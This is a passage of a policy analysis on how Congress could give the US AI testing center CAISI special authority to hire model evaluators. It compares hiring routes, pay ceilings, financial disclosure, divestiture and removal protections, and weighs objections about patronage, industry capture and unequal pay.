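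No prominent proposal for AI evaluators seems to take Title 42 as its model. That is understandable, since the congressional bills could build on an existing clause for NIST. That clause has had mixed results. It has a pay ceiling and, for now, a limit on the number of appointments, both of which section 209(f) lacks. But neither it nor the clauses copied from it address the conflicts of interest that did the most damage at NIH.

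### Other ways to bring people in

The table compares the main routes. CAISI cannot use the two Pentagon programs, but Congress could copy them. One law lets the research agency DARPA and a few other defense offices appoint scientists and engineers for about four years. Another lets the Pentagon appoint Highly Qualified Experts for up to five years.

| Route | Speed | Pay ceiling | Length | Financial disclosure | Protection from removal |
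|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST technical experts | No rating or ranking | About $290,000 | No limit | Depends on the post | Probably an appeal after two years |
| Direct hire | No rating or ranking | $197,200 | Permanent or fixed term | Usually confidential | Usually an appeal after one year |
| Defense research experts | No rating or ranking | About $228,000 in base pay for most, plus extra payments | Four years, plus up to two | Depends on the post | None when the term ends |
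| Highly Qualified Experts | No rating or ranking | About $228,000 in base pay, plus extra payments | Five years, plus one | Depends on the post | None when the term ends |
| Part-time experts (special government employees) | Three to six months | Usually the GS-15 rate | 130 days a year | Usually confidential | Little |
| Staff on loan from universities and non-profits | Three to six months | Home employer's salary | Two years, plus up to two | Depends on the post | Either side can end the loan |
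| Outside contractors | Slow to arrange, then fast | Whatever the contract allows | Length of the contract | Set by the contract | None |

The Institute for Law & AI found that even supposedly quick appointments routinely take three to six months. It estimates that a Secret clearance takes several months and the highest clearances take six months to more than a year. A special hiring law would not shorten the wait for a clearance, and that wait matters more now that some of the government's model testing is classified.

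Agencies often make part-time appointments under the law on experts and consultants, which bars appointees from doing work that regular employees already do. A part-time expert could advise on how to test a model for biological risks but might not be allowed to join the team that runs the test. An expert who keeps a company job for the other 235 days of the year would also still have a conflict of interest.

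Loans from universities avoid some of this, but they exclude companies, where most of the relevant people work. Both think tanks would allow loans from companies. Salvador and colleagues would extend a Pentagon exchange program that brings in company staff for limited periods, while the Institute suggests changing the 1970 staff-exchange law, with safeguards against undue influence. Borrowing company staff is probably the worst option for a body that tests those companies' models. The conflict rule treats an employer's financial interests as the employee's own, so an OpenAI researcher on loan could not test OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's competitors would be unlikely to welcome the same person testing theirs.

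Contractors are useful for building software or supplying specialists in a narrow field. They can be ready within days if the agency has a contract in place and pays to keep them on call. But section 208 covers only officers and employees, so the agency has to write its own conflict-of-interest rules into the contract. Contractors are also not allowed to make decisions reserved for the government. The Senate bill would require each contractor doing AI work under it, and the head of the agency, to certify that the contractor will not make such decisions.

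For a team that tests models from competing companies all year, full-time employees therefore seem the best choice, with the other routes filling gaps.

### An AI authority, clause by clause

HHS had no limit on the number of Title 42 posts, and by 2010 it had 6,697 Title 42 appointees, including nurses. EPA had a limit and stayed well below it. A limit helps reserve the power for exceptional cases, but a limit of 15 posts would not be tight at CAISI, where it would equal half the staff.

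The budget would be the first limit on hiring. If each expert earned $290,000 and overheads rose in proportion to salary, as in the earlier estimate from the Institute for Progress, each would cost about $520,000 a year. Fifteen experts would cost $7.8 million of CAISSI's $10 million appropriation. The remaining $2.2 million would pay for six ordinary testers, with nothing left for computing. The $20 million that the House bill authorizes would pay for the same 15 experts and about 35 others. The science committee put off deciding both the number of posts and the budget, and Congress should set them together.

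A hiring authority for AI evaluators should name the types of job it covers. HHS did not define "scientific" until 2012, and the doubtful appointments auditors found included a post in pastoral care. The phrase "scientific, engineering, and professional personnel" is even broader, since it could also cover lawyers and accountants. A better clause would cover people who design, run or review technical tests of AI models, and those who directly supervise them. It should not require a doctorate, since CAISI's own job notices don't require one.

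The NIST clause handles pay well because it sets a ceiling in the statute and overrides other compensation laws in the same sentence, so determining what an expert may earn won't require a long legal opinion. The ceiling also moves with the Vice President's salary, while EPA's fixed limit of $250,000 lost 35% of its buying power. For a researcher with a $500,000 company package, the NIST ceiling would close about 31% of the pay gap, slightly more than HHS's usual limit would.

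The clause has no rule for choosing a salary below the ceiling. Auditors found no adequate explanation of pay in more than half of the HHS fellowship files they checked. AISI's published levels seem a better model than negotiating pay with each recruit.

**Fixed terms.** Appointments of three or four years would suit AI testing, but the NIST clause and those copied from it do not require a time limit. The Labor clause does, but its renewal process would be risky for evaluators. To keep someone, an official must act and explain the decision to the President, but the official can drop them by doing nothing. HHS lost scientists this way in 2025. A single term of about four years would be safer, as would requiring written reasons for *refusing* to renew.

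**Disclosure tied to duties.** None of the hiring clauses covers financial disclosure. The NIST clause sets no minimum pay, so it may reopen the gap that hid consulting income at NIH. If the Office of Government Ethics still applies its 1998 test, which is based on a position's minimum pay, an evaluator earning $290,000 might have to file only a confidential report rather than a public one.

Congress could base financial disclosure on a person's duties, regardless of pay. Anyone being considered for a job designing, running or approving tests of a specific company's models would report all holdings in AI developers, and their value, to the agency's ethics officials before receiving an offer. The public would see only a list of the companies whose models the person may not help test.

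**Proof of divestiture.** The case of the EPA scientist who kept his stock is a good reason to set a deadline for divestiture and ask for a copy of the brokerage statement. For shares in a private company, the deadline should run from the first date the owner can sell. None of the clauses includes these requirements, but NIST could adopt them now as agency policy.

HHS staff made more than 400 different entries in the field for an appointment's legal authority. A spreadsheet would be enough to record that authority for 15 people. The Senate bill addresses the problem for the wrong group. It would require inspectors general to audit each year how many "temporary fellows" an agency uses on work under the bill, who pays them and which authority it hired them under. The bill defines these fellows as people who are not federal employees, so Congress would learn more about CAISSI's unpaid consultants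 than about the 30 best-paid scientists at NIST.

The NIST clause sets aside laws on appointing, counting, classifying and paying people, but not laws on dismissing them. Under the reasoning in Renu Lal's case, an expert hired under it would probably gain the right to appeal a dismissal after two years. The Labor clause limits a first appointment to 24 months, which is just short enough to leave most people without that right.

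Two years is a long time for evaluators to work without protection from dismissal, since part of their job is to report bad news. Congress could protect them from the first day against being dismissed over a test result, and send disputes to a panel that includes members from outside the department. The case for protecting the director is different, because an administration has a fair claim to choose who sets the center's priorities. Even a good law protecting evaluators would probably not have saved Collin Burns's job.

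**Reports to Congress.** The House bill requires a yearly report on the center's "talent or personnel gaps", which is helpful but would not show how the special hiring power works. The Labor clause requires a report on the number of appointees, their qualifications and duties, and what they achieved. A report on evaluators should also give their pay before and after joining, how long posts stayed vacant, how many candidates declined an offer and why, and how many tests each evaluator had to miss because of a conflict. Since it would cover only 15 people, the report would have to give pay in ranges to protect their privacy.

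### The case against a special law

Some opponents fear patronage, because a clause that lets a cabinet secretary hire people without following the laws on appointment and pay would also let the secretary hire a friend as "professional personnel" at a salary of $290,000. The White House has already shown a close interest in who works at CAISI.

Supporters can answer that there is no good evidence that HHS used either Title 42 clause to place political allies, and that a government that wants to favor its allies has other ways to do so. This is only partly reassuring, because HHS managers mostly used the power for laboratory jobs that few political allies would want, and jobs that influence decisions about AI companies are more tempting. The better answer is to add a merit test. Members of the senior biomedical service must have three colleagues certify that they are qualified, and AISI had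 to get a regulator's agreement on its interviews before it could skip open competition. None of the American bills has a comparable requirement, so the favoritism objection holds against them as written.

Higher pay could increase the risk of industry capture by attracting more people from AI companies, who own shares in those companies and may want to return to them. The House draft would go further by letting the center charge large AI developers fees that would help pay the testers' salaries. Drug companies have long paid fees to the FDA. Such fees make an agency less dependent on Congress, but they also give it a reason to keep the companies that pay them content.

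Evaluators with the necessary skills would probably have to come from the companies. Outside vendors depend on the companies even more directly, since a company that dislikes a vendor's results can hire another one. People with company experience are less of a risk if they have sold their shares and if outsiders can check their work. The House bill only partly provides for outside checks. It allows the director to publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate", but forbids the center to release developer-provided information without the developer's consent. A law that raised pay without providing for disclosure or publication would probably make capture more likely.

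Unequal pay is a less serious objection, but it would be a bigger problem than it was at EPA because 15 of the center's 30 staff would hold the higher-paid posts. They could earn up to $290,000, while their colleagues, some doing nearly the same tests, could earn no more than $197,200. That gap would be hard to defend as a premium for rare skills. Congress could reduce the resentment by tying the higher pay to the job rather than the person, so that anyone qualified for the same work could compete for it.

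The most practical objection to Title 42 appointments is that direct hire already suffices. CAISI can quickly hire almost any qualified American, Christiano joined on ordinary federal terms, and AISI built a much larger team while paying no more. The objection is right about speed, but Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, takes the other side on pay. He told a House hearing that recruiting for government is difficult, and harder still for testing experts who could easily earn more at a company, FedScoop reported. He has an interest in a bigger center, but he presumably also hears about the candidates who say no.

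Neither side has produced figures, although the 15 posts at NIST have offered a small test since 2022. Before Congress doubles that number or removes the limit, it could ask NIST how many posts it has filled, what salaries it offered, and how many people turned them down. Doubling the number would not help if NIST left posts empty because it lacked the money to pay for them. The case for expanding the authority would be much stronger than it is now if NIST had filled all 15 and still lost good candidates over pay.
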